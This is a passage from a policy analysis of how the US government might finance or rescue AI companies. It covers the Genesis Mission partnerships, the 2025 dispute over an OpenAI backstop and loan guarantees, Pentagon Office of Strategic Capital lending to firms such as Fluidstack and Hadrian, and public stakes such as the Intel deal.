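- Solstice, also at Argonne and also from Oracle, is much larger, with a planned 100,000 Nvidia chips.

A government laboratory normally buys or leases a supercomputer with appropriated money and gives scientists time on it. An Energy Department official told Reuters that under the AMD partnership, the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. The department also described its deal with Nvidia and Oracle as a public-private partnership that includes industry investment. It has not published a full account of how the partners split the costs or the computing time.

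The arrangement helps explain the $1.2 billion request. Even if companies pay for the chips, the government still needs power, cooling, buildings and staff. The administration wanted the hydrogen money largely to operate the machines and upgrade the laboratories around them. The White House's *Department of Energy*, a chapter of the budget request, counts seven supercomputers at the two laboratories, while Zhang names three, presumably because the chapter includes later and smaller ones.

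Other companies give the mission computing and access to their models. Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model). In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of such support, including some direct funding, and by November the total was $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson. The dollar values probably overstate what the companies give up, since spare computing costs them less than they charge customers. Still, these pledges are more than five times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the department's Genesis work.

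In these partnerships, private companies pay for part of a public programme, which is the opposite of the state substituting for private capital. A credit squeeze could therefore hurt Genesis as well as the laboratories. Oracle, which supplies two of the machines, already has the lowest credit rating of the hyperscalers, and a company that needs cash can easily cut free computing for scientists.

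### Training a frontier model on public machines

As it stands, Genesis would not pay for a frontier training run that a private laboratory could no longer afford. Its public money comes from Congress and the agencies and funds scientific research. Teams get it by winning a competition or through an agency's ordinary budget, and no payment depends on private finance failing. The Senate's entire ceiling for Genesis is about what four hyperscalers expected to spend every six hours in 2026.

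The mission could offer a struggling AI laboratory computing time, though. The order provides for large-scale model training on the platform and directs the energy secretary to make agreements with companies that have advanced AI. These can include cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory may share staff, equipment and facilities with a company but may not give it money. An AI developer could in principle train a model on Solstice under such an agreement.

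Solstice is large enough for this to matter in practice. In 2024 xAI opened a training cluster with the same number of chips, from an older Nvidia generation, and it was then one of the biggest in the world. By late 2026 the leading developers were using far more chips, so a laboratory with only Solstice would probably fall behind, but it could continue serious work. Its computing time would have to come from the scientists for whom the department wanted the machine, and from any share that belongs to Oracle or Nvidia.

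The usual terms for outside users would be another obstacle. The Energy Department generally lets researchers use its facilities free if they publish their results, and charges the full cost if they keep them private. A frontier developer does not publish its model weights, so it would normally have to pay the full cost, which a company in a financing gap could not afford. The secretary might negotiate different terms or Congress might change the rules, perhaps in return for a government right to use the finished model.

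The government could also continue the work without the company. The national laboratories have secure sites, experience with classified research and some of the country's largest computers, and they could hire researchers from a failed AI laboratory. The national laboratories are already supposed to build AI models for science. A general model would need far more computing and a much larger budget, but officials could expand an existing programme, which is usually quicker than creating an agency. Aschenbrenner expected a secret government project to grow out of a national emergency, and Genesis would be a natural place to start such a project.

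## OpenAI's talk of a federal backstop and the dispute over bailouts

Three weeks before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the federal government could guarantee the debt behind AI chips. A guarantee would do much more than a research programme to keep a laboratory running after lenders lost confidence in it. Friar withdrew the remark the same day and the White House rejected the idea the next day, but her remark started a dispute over AI bailouts that was still going on in December 2026.

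### What OpenAI had already asked for

On 27 October 2025, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, describing a race with China over electricity (Lehane, 2025). China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Lehane wanted a national target of 100 new gigawatts a year.

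Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. The credit covers 35 percent of an investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A one-gigawatt data centre costing $27 billion would qualify for a credit of about $9.5 billion if the whole cost were eligible. Owners can take the credit in cash even if they owe no tax. At the Stargate sites, Oracle or a developer usually owns the buildings and chips, so OpenAI would benefit mainly through lower rents.

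Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but for manufacturers of products such as transformers, cables and electrical steel. He suggested using Title III of the Defense Production Act and the Energy Department's lending office. None of this depended on private finance failing. Lehane expected the tax credit to "unlock private capital", so it would supplement private money.

### 5 to 7 November 2025

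On Wednesday 5 November, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking for support from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will advance. When the interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, she then praised the government for understanding that AI is a "strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China.

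Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the private sector and the government must both play their part in building industrial capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, where she explained what a guarantee does for a borrower before Krouse asked her to confirm it. But she also told Krouse that nothing was under way, so she was probably describing something OpenAI would like rather than something it was already negotiating.

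A podcast released the same day made matters worse, because in it Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort". Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* discussed the two remarks together. The next day, in a post that CIOL reproduced, Altman explained that he had been talking about catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not data centre debts.

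David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in response on Thursday 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in full in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*). He offered instead to make permitting and power generation easier.

A few hours later, Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* quotes him as adding, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He also suggested that governments might build and own a reserve of computing power, as long as they kept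 the gains.

On Friday, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans for a backstop and was not considering one (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)). The October letter made the news that evening. Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, argued that it contradicted Altman (The Decoder, *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025)).

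They were half right, because a tax credit for data centres is plainly a subsidy, but the guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers, so Altman's statement about guarantees was accurate. Altman replied that such help was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to PYMNTS. The tax credit could be worth more than a loan guarantee. If lenders financed 70 percent of a $27 billion site and a guarantee cut their interest rate by 2.75 percentage points (the gap between the safest and riskiest debt in Anthropic's chip deal), the owner would save about $520 million a year. Those savings would take 18 years to match the tax credit.

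### How a guarantee moves the loss

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a year to build a data centre. The company has a 10 percent chance of failing, in which case the lender can sell the data centre for $6 billion. The lender could safely earn 5 percent by lending to the Treasury instead, so to do as well on average, it must charge the company 10 percent interest. It would then get back $11 billion nine times in ten and $6 billion one time in ten, for an average of $10.5 billion.

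If the government guarantees the loan, the lender faces no risk and accepts 5 percent, which cuts the company's interest from $1 billion to $500 million. If the company fails, the Treasury pays the lender $10.5 billion, recovers $6 billion from the sale and loses $4.5 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that loss costs taxpayers $450 million on average. The company saves the same amount on average, because it saves $500 million in the nine cases out of ten in which it pays its debt.

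The government can charge a fee for taking the risk. If the company had to pay $500 million whenever it survived, taxpayers would break even on average, and the company would pay as much as it would have without the guarantee. A guarantee helps the company only if the government charges less than the risk justifies or private lenders charge more.

In a credit squeeze, lenders may well want more. If they demanded 14 percent for the same loan, a guarantee with the $500 million fee would save the company $400 million at no average cost to taxpayers. But the lenders might be right to worry. If the chance of failure is really 40 percent and the data centre would sell for only $3 billion, taxpayers would lose $3 billion on average before any fee.

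AI companies depend on the same customers and investors, so a government that guaranteed 20 such loans could see all 20 fail in the same year, when few buyers would want a data centre. The loss would then be far larger than the $9 billion it might expect from an average of two failures.

Friar's point about the loan-to-value ratio matters more for how much risk companies take. Say lenders will advance 70 percent of the price of a $10 billion data centre without a guarantee, and 90 percent with one. The company fails, and the data centre sells for $6 billion. Leaving out interest, the $4 billion loss falls like this:

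| Who loses | 70 percent loan, no guarantee | 90 percent loan, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers | Nothing | $3 billion |

With the guarantee, shareholders who have $3 billion can build three data centres instead of one, and they keep all the profit if things go well. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take bigger risks when somebody else bears part of the loss. A government can reduce it by guaranteeing only part of each loan, so that lenders still have a reason to check the borrower, or by making shareholders put in more of their own money.

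Lenders were eager to finance data centres in November 2025, so the guarantee Friar described would at first have helped AI companies borrow more from private lenders at lower rates. It would have become a substitute for private capital only if lenders had later kept lending to these companies solely because the Treasury guaranteed the loans.

### The case against a rescue

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspected that OpenAI was deliberately making itself too big to fail. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) on 18 November, she asked Sacks and Kratsios whether they planned an explicit or implicit backstop. She called guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but objected that in this case the public would take the risk while executives and investors kept the gains.

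Sacks had not answered by late January, when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman. She pointed out that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry, and that industry-wide guarantees would help OpenAI just as much. She asked how much a guarantee would cut OpenAI's interest bill, and what the company would do if its models stopped improving.

The AI Now Institute's co-director went further, telling Warren's committee in June 2026 that a bailout was "arguably already underway" and that Americans were absorbing the industry's risks (Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). The institute defines a bailout as government support meant to prevent a collapse, and its examples include export promotion and federal agencies' use of AI. Most of the examples don't fit that definition, because the industry was raising record sums when the government adopted these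 policies.

Myers West is more persuasive on debt. Technology companies often borrow through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off their balance sheets. This makes it hard for regulators and investors to see who would lose money in a bust, and a government that can't tell how far losses will spread is more likely to rescue everyone.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also wants politicians to prepare to refuse bailouts. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer sees signs of a speculative bubble and expects large technology companies to ask for help when it bursts. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, adds a political argument. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Barack Obama's administration was crippled by the belief that he had rescued bankers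 and left ordinary people to fend for themselves. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI executives.

Some conservatives draw a similar lesson from 2008. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) recalls that the bank rescues helped create the Tea Party, the Republican movement against federal spending, and complains that Republicans are now leading the return to "too big to fail".

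Moral hazard does not require a formal promise, because lenders who expect a rescue will lend too cheaply whatever officials say. There was little sign of this in the autumn of 2026, when insurance against a CoreWeave default cost more than ever. Lenders may still have expected Washington to save OpenAI, but not a neocloud such as CoreWeave. A rescue need not reward everyone who took risks, since a government can wipe out the shareholders and dismiss the executives. Imposing losses on lenders is much harder, because a rescue is usually meant to keep them lending.

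### Setting terms before a crash

Ramzanali, who opposes a bailout in his paper *After the AI Crash*, argues that an unprepared Congress would hurry in a crisis and adopt whatever was ready instead of reforms that take time to design. He wants Congress to start debating those reforms now, including limits on circular financing, more generous unemployment insurance, and a law separating companies that build AI models from those that own data centres. That law would be modelled on the 1933 act that split ordinary banking from investment banking. If the government does end up helping companies, he wants the public to get something of comparable value, such as shares.

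The difference between Ramzanali's position and the Revolving Door Project's matters because a politician who has promised never to pay has no reason to negotiate conditions, and so may end up paying without any if a crash is frightening enough. But publishing the terms of a rescue lets lenders know that one is possible. Which danger is greater depends on whether, in a real crisis, politicians would keep a promise never to pay. In 2008 Congress rejected a bank rescue and then passed a revised one four days later.

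### The argument from China

Few people have openly argued for an AI bailout, but some have noticed that the usual arguments about China support one. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Semafor, thought a backstop was "not as insane as it sounds". If winning the AI race with China is existential, he wrote, public money is the "natural endpoint". On this view, losing a few hundred billion dollars on bad loans would be less bad than letting China take a permanent military lead.

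The United States could keep the data centres and the researchers without rescuing the current shareholders, because its bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court reduces its debts and hands it to new owners.

But bankruptcy may work less well for a frontier laboratory than for an airline. Researchers can leave within days, and AI chips lose value quickly during the proceedings. A bankrupt company also needs new loans to pay its staff and suppliers, and it might not find a lender in a credit squeeze. General Motors could not find one in 2009, so the government lent it the money. Someone who takes the China argument seriously could therefore support public loans to keep the laboratory running through a bankruptcy in which its investors still took losses. The loans would count as substituting state funding for private capital, and the investors' losses would answer much of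 the moral hazard objection.

### If one company fails, or all of them

In August 2025 Sacks welcomed the fact that five American companies were "vigorously competing" on frontier models, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. When he replied to Friar in November, he cited that competition as a reason not to rescue any of the companies.

The argument is good when a single company fails because of bad management. Rivals would take its customers and hire its researchers, and they could rent its data centres, much as Microsoft took over the site next to Abilene.

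However, the five are not independent. Myers West lists OpenAI's commitments to buy computing: $300 billion from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave. If OpenAI failed, its suppliers would lose about $610 billion of expected sales, and their lenders would probably become wary of the rest of the industry. Anthropic, which depends on borrowed money for its chips, might then struggle for reasons unrelated to its own models.

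Even then, Sacks's argument would still partly hold. Google and Meta pay for their models mostly from advertising, and could keep training new ones by postponing some construction. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be in far more trouble. A general loss of finance would therefore probably leave the United States with two or three frontier developers, progressing more slowly. Sacks did not address whether that would be tolerable, which depends on how fast China's developers are moving.

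On 24 November 2025, the day of the Genesis order, he cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had produced about half of that year's economic growth, and wrote that a reversal would risk recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added. Many readers took this as a hint of a bailout. The next day he wrote that this reading puzzled him, that he opposed a bailout and that he did not think one was needed (Asianet Newsable).

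Estimates of AI's share of US economic growth vary widely. Ramzanali cites an estimate of over 90 percent for the first half of 2025, and Fortune (2026) calculated more than three-quarters for the first quarter of 2026. Such figures overstate AI's contribution because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and imports add nothing to its GDP.

In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, the economist Josh Bivens doubts that AI spending is all that keeps the country out of a recession, though he thinks unemployment would probably rise without it. He also estimates that a $10 trillion stock market loss would reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, because people usually cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose. By the same rule, the loss of more than $20 trillion that Ramzanali fears would reduce spending by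 at least $400 billion.

Bivens recommends that the government respond to a recession in the standard way, by spending more or taxing less until demand recovers. If Sacks had this in mind, his two statements are compatible, because a government can send money to households and build roads without lending anything to OpenAI. But this stimulus would not fund the training of AI models, so a government more worried about China than about unemployment would still face the question Sacks left open.

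### After the share falls of 2026

Sacks had left his White House post by May 2026. When technology shares fell that October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that AI posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). His view matters because the Federal Reserve needs the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending. But he spoke two weeks before the worst day of the sell-off, and an official who did see a systemic risk would have good reason not to say so in public.

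On 29 October, the day of Alphabet's fall, Maxine Waters, Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against an AI bailout. Waters is the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, and Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus. "A.I. companies that fail should go bankrupt," Casar said in the announcement by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026). The sponsors want federal help to go to workers and retirees. They would also make executives who took excessive risks give back their gains, including yachts and survival bunkers, according to *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026).

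The resolution also covers banks and other financial firms that lent to the industry, but it is nonbinding, as Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. In the conservative column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to adopt the same position.

Five days later Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Waters is now in line to chair her committee, and Casar wants an early vote, though he will have to reintroduce the resolution in January. Data centres had been an issue across the country, with 41 ballot measures in ten states. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers most supportive of data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. This is only indirect evidence of voters' views on bailouts,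 because voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. If most of those lawmakers were Republicans, the national swing against their party would also explain some of the losses.

As shares kept falling, the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats on 20 November to reject public funds for the industry "under any circumstance" (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026)). The party's leaders, who had not sponsored the Waters and Casar resolution, have a reason to be careful. Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, describes their problem as cutting power bills without stalling the investment that helps drive the economy. The campaigners Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think Congress has already given the industry a covert bailout through November's permitting act.

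From January, any new appropriation for AI companies will need Democratic votes to pass, but the emergency tools that Waters and Casar oppose can be used without a vote. One is the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The law already bars it from lending to insolvent borrowers, but not to companies that are solvent on paper and cannot borrow elsewhere. Many AI companies would describe themselves that way in a credit squeeze. The other is the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury secretary controls with the president's approval. Bessent used it in October 2025 for a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina, but that amount would cover only about ten days of four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. Congress could restrict both tools by law, but Trump could veto the restriction.

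## Pentagon loans to AI infrastructure

In September 2026, ten months after OpenAI disowned the idea of a federal guarantee, the Wall Street Journal reported that Fluidstack was negotiating for a loan of about $5 billion from the Pentagon. Fluidstack is a neocloud whose main customers include Google and Anthropic. The money would come from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies working on technologies critical to national security. The loan would be more than ten times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the Energy Department's Genesis work, though Fluidstack would have to pay it back.

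### What the office can fund

Defence secretary Lloyd Austin founded the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to draw private money into technologies the military needs. A year later Congress gave it the power to make and guarantee loans, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Announces Release of Fiscal Year 2025 Investment Strategy* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The law now covers 34 categories of technology, listed in PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital*, and AI is not one of them. Chip manufacturing, batteries and solar power are on the list, and Congress added nuclear energy in December 2025, so the office could fairly easily lend for a chip factory or for a reactor that powers a data centre. A loan for the data centre itself would be harder to justify, and one for a training run harder still, though categories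 such as "decision science" and "data fabric" are vague enough to support an argument for either.

The office may not fund a technology with only military uses. It must charge at least the interest rate the Treasury pays on similar debt, unless the defence secretary finds the investment vital to national security. When it chooses between projects, it must consider whether the borrower is creditworthy and whether federal help would let the work start sooner. Its power to make new loans ends in October 2028 unless Congress extends it.

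At first, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital could lend only $984 million in total, in equipment loans of up to $150 million each. Its director, David Lorch, says it can now lend "over $210 billion" and that he mainly wants to make loans of $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding, Focusing On Loans*. Nearly all of the increase came from the tax law of July 2025.

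The office also changed how it chooses borrowers. The Biden administration had set up an open application process with slow, methodical vetting. Faturechi, a ProPublica reporter, found that the new leaders, who include former Wall Street executives, seek out companies themselves and rely more on their personal contacts.

### How a small appropriation supports large loans

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress funds only the expected loss on a federal loan. This loss, called the credit subsidy, is the present value of what the government expects to pay out minus what it expects to get back.

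Suppose the office lends a neocloud $5 billion at the Treasury's own borrowing rate. It estimates a one-in-five chance of default and expects to recover half of the debt in a default. The expected loss, which is the loan's subsidy, is 10 percent, or $500 million, and Congress must appropriate that much before the office can lend. The Treasury borrows the other $4.5 billion and expects the neocloud's repayments to cover it. A higher interest rate would reduce the subsidy. If the loan later does worse than the office expected, the Treasury covers the extra loss without another vote in Congress. An office that is too optimistic about repayment can therefore lend far more than Congress thought it was paying for.

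The $200 billion figure depends on a much lower loss rate than the budget now assumes. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) lists $288 million of subsidy money for the office in 2025 and $1.45 billion in 2026, or about $1.74 billion in all. That would support $200 billion of loans only if the office expected to lose less than one cent on the dollar. The budget now assumes a loss of about ten cents because many of the borrowers are young companies, and at that rate $1.74 billion supports about $17 billion of loans. The office had already committed more than $4.5 billion by January 2026.

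In April 2026 the office asked for another $20 billion so that it could use its full capacity. The administration wants Congress to provide the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said before the midterms that the administration would keep seeking defence money this way whatever the result. Democrats take over both chambers in January, so he has little time left to get the $20 billion without their votes.

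### The Fluidstack talks

Fluidstack started in London in 2017 and is now headquartered in New York. It has signed long leases on data centre sites in several states. Google guarantees some of those leases, which keeps Fluidstack's borrowing costs fairly low, according to ServerNews' *Пентагон ведёт переговоры о предоставлении $5 млрд неооблачному стартапу Fluidstack* (2026) ("Pentagon in talks to provide $5 billion to neocloud start-up Fluidstack").

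Fluidstack would use the Pentagon loan to strengthen the American supply chain for data centres and expand production of some of their components, not to build another data centre. In late August, Trump had declared an emergency over the country's dependence on foreign electrical equipment for data centres, and the government restricted some of that equipment. The loan would help American factories replace the restricted imports. In October 2025, OpenAI had asked for similar help for manufacturers of transformers and cables.

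Private investors were still funding Fluidstack when the talks became public. 凤凰网's *AI烧钱烧到五角大楼坐不住，50亿美元加码基础设施* (2026) ("AI burns so much cash that the Pentagon can't sit still") reported that the company had recently raised $830 million and then another $1.5 billion, in a round led by the trading firm Jane Street that valued it at about $18 billion. This suggests the loan would add to private capital. But borrowing cheaply for its suppliers' factories would also leave Fluidstack more of its own cash for chips and rent, which could help it through a squeeze like the one that hit other neoclouds in November.

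Fluidstack's deal had not closed by 15 September, and its terms could still change. It had probably not been announced by late November either. Faturechi and Davis (2026), in *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*, described a possible $15 billion loan to another company as ten times the Pentagon's largest recent lending deal, which implies that the largest was $1.5 billion. However, the Pentagon said that week that it had agreed to multibillion-dollar deals it had not yet made public, and Fluidstack's could be one of them.

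Title III of the Defense Production Act offers the Pentagon another way to finance power equipment for AI. In June 2022 President Biden made the finding that Title III requires for transformers and other grid components, which data centres also need. This was before the AI building boom. Congress then provided money, which the Energy Department awarded mainly to makers of heat pumps. It is unclear whether money under the act has since gone to AI data centres or their power supply. The emergency that Trump declared in August could let him waive the act's $50 million limit, but he would still need an appropriation.

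### What the office has signed

Most of the deals the office has announced are conditional commitments. The office agrees to lend if the company first meets financial, legal and technical requirements, so a signed deal does not mean the company has received any money. In November 2025, for example, the office announced an $80 million loan to ReElement, a rare-earth producer. Officials then found problems with the company's revenue projections and its ability to scale up, and by May 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly considering not making the loan.

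| Borrower | Loan | What it would pay for | Private money alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiQuantum | Up to $150 million | Test equipment and cooling for prototype quantum computers | The company's own investment |
| LeoLabs | $150 million | Radars that track objects in orbit | $150 million |
| Stoke Space | $150 million | A second launchpad at Cape Canaveral | Some |
| Phoenix Tailings | $500 million | Plants that process rare earths | $500 million |

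Of these loans, PsiQuantum's has the justification closest to AI. When the Pentagon announced it, it called quantum computing, "Super Intelligence" and semiconductors foundations of future economic and military advantage. The company is also getting $125 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $100 million from the Commerce Department, according to *Pentagon offers PsiQuantum a conditional loan of up to $150m* (Dina, 2026). Public money is a large part of its recent funding, although private investors are still involved. An AI laboratory could make the same security argument, but it would need a much larger loan.

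The LeoLabs commitment is a clearer example of the office's preference for lending alongside other investors. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026) reports that other investors match the loan dollar for dollar, for a total of $300 million. Defense Daily reported the same equal split for Phoenix Tailings. The office also lends to investment funds. Fortune (2026) described a loan of up to $150 million to Mare Liberum, a maritime technology fund, on the condition that the fund raise another $120 million from private investors.

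The office offered the chipmaker Wolfspeed up to $1.5 billion the day before it announced the PsiQuantum loan. Wolfspeed had gone through bankruptcy in 2025, so it is closer than the companies in the table to a borrower that private investors had once given up on. But its creditors had written off much of its debt before the Pentagon's offer.

### The Hadrian proposal

On 24 November 2026, Faturechi and Davis reported that the Pentagon was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, a Californian start-up that builds factories run with AI and robots. The loan would pay for a dozen factories to make munitions, drones and other equipment. It would be almost twice what investors valued the company at that summer. Hadrian uses AI but does not supply computing power for it, so the proposal is relevant here mainly as a test of how far beyond AI infrastructure the Pentagon might lend.

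A Pentagon spokesperson denied that the deal was for $15 billion, saying that the talks were at an early stage and that the size under discussion was not extraordinary (Kimmins, 2026, *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*). This account is consistent with a loan of several billion dollars.

The office could hardly afford a $15 billion loan. At an expected loss of 10 percent, the loan would need $1.5 billion of subsidy, nearly all that Congress gave the office for 2025 and 2026 combined. The office has already used some of that money, and it expects to lose more than 10 percent on loans to many fast-growing companies.

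*Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises another objection from former defence officials. The government would lend Hadrian the money to build its factories and then buy the weapons they made, and Hadrian would repay the loan from that income. This resembles the circular financing that worries Ramzanali. The Office of Strategic Capital's *OSC Credit Program FAQs* (2024) ruled out loans to projects that would get most of their revenue from federal sources. If that rule still applies, it would also stop the office from lending to an AI laboratory that had lost its commercial customers and relied on Pentagon contracts.

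Hadrian's investors include 1789 Capital, a venture firm that Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, joined as a partner after the 2024 election. The firm says it has a minority stake and does not get involved in government contracts its companies seek. Trump Jr.'s lawyer said his client had no role in Hadrian being considered for any contract, and the Pentagon says political connections play no part in its funding decisions.

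An earlier deal strengthens the concern. In November 2025 the office announced a $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth magnet maker with fewer than 50 employees. 1789 Capital had invested in the company about three months earlier. Faturechi reported that the request for the loan came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr., and that Pentagon staff finished the review in weeks, when it usually takes many months. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. did not speak to Navarro about Vulcan and did not know how the deal came about.

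Three Democratic senators asked the Pentagon office for the terms of its loan to Vulcan Elements and the names of every White House official who had contacted its staff about it (Office of Senator Schiff, *Letter to DOD re Vulcan Elements Loan*, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general began auditing contracts and loans to defence start-ups on 20 November, according to Erfan. Three days later Jamie Raskin, who is due to chair the House Judiciary Committee from January, asked Hadrian for documents.

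The Vulcan loan suggests that the office could move fast enough to help in a credit squeeze if the White House wanted it to. But the same freedom would let officials choose which AI company to save based on its investors. House Democrats who already suspect favouritism would probably be slow to give the office another $20 billion.

### Lending after private investors have left

When the office makes a direct loan, GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires at least 80 percent of the total capital for "the specific technology" to come from non-federal sources. Read strictly, a $5 billion loan would need $20 billion from those sources, so the law seems to prevent the office from replacing private capital.

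The office does not appear to read the rule that way. In its 2024 guidance, it offered to cover up to 80 percent of a project's cost, and in the LeoLabs deal it would provide half. The office may be counting everything that others have ever invested in the technology, including before the new project. If so, the rule would barely restrict a loan to a leading AI laboratory, which has already received tens of billions of dollars from investors. Congress also made the rule harder to enforce in December 2025, when it added that every loan agreement the office signs "shall be conclusively presumed" to comply with the law.

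The rule does not cover loan guarantees, which could get banks lending again in a credit squeeze. But the 2027 budget still describes guarantees through private banks as a product the office plans to develop, so the office might not be ready to offer them at short notice.

The terms of individual deals could be more of an obstacle than the law. If LeoLabs' other investors pulled out, the company would lose the $150 million match and might lose the Pentagon's commitment too. Mare Liberum would get nothing unless it found its $120 million. Terms like these work well when investors are hesitant, because each side is reassured by the other's commitment, but they also mean that public funding is withdrawn when private funding is. The office could presumably drop these terms in an emergency. It already argues in its budget request that private lenders often won't finance critical technologies,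 while foreign competitors get direct state support. So far, though, it has mostly applied that argument to young manufacturers that had never attracted enough private debt.

Even without the match, the credit subsidy would limit how much the office could lend. An expected loss of 10 percent might still be reasonable in a credit squeeze, but it might be 40 percent after a loss of belief in AI. At 40 percent, the office's $1.74 billion would support only about $4.3 billion of loans, less than the Fluidstack loan alone.

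A laboratory whose investors have left may also need a buyer for its shares more than another lender. Draft provisions of the 2027 defence policy bill would let the office buy shares, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026).

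## Proposals for government stakes in AI companies

If Congress let the Pentagon's lending office buy shares, the Pentagon would join other departments that already do. In August 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to buy about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Within a year, politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders were proposing public stakes in the leading AI developers too. Unlike the Intel deal, nearly every one of these proposals would have the companies hand over shares without payment.

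### How the government came to own a tenth of Intel

Intel was still waiting for $8.9 billion that the Biden administration had awarded it under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. According to *Wind of change*, in the newsletter betterthanrandom, the Trump administration used this money to buy new Intel shares at $20.47 each, so it didn't need a new vote in Congress. The stake is passive and comes with no board seat. The administration justified it on national-security grounds, because Intel could become an American alternative to Taiwan's chip factories.

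Intel therefore gave up a tenth of its ownership for money it already expected, but it got $5.7 billion within days, without first having to meet the grants' construction milestones. Private investors were also still willing to fund the company. SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion in the same week, and Nvidia announced another $5 billion in September.

The investment did very well on paper. At $120 a share, the price when the newsletter appeared, the government's holding was worth about $52 billion. But Patterson and Mallaby pointed out in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the government would struggle to turn that into cash. A large sale would push the price down and weaken the company the government wanted to strengthen. Mallaby also recounted a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had phoned other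 technology bosses and pressed them to consider Intel as a supplier. Such help may be worth more to a company than the original investment.

Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the council, found about 30 between January 2025 and the summer of 2026. They were worth $26.7 billion and were mostly in areas such as minerals, chips and quantum computing. Some involve warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The Pentagon also attaches warrants to some of its loans. Hillman thinks most of the deals meet two conditions: the technology matters strategically, and private investors are not putting enough into it. OpenAI met only the first, and he has compared a government stake in it to political insurance. A frontier laboratory that could no longer raise money would meet both.

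### The proposals of 2026

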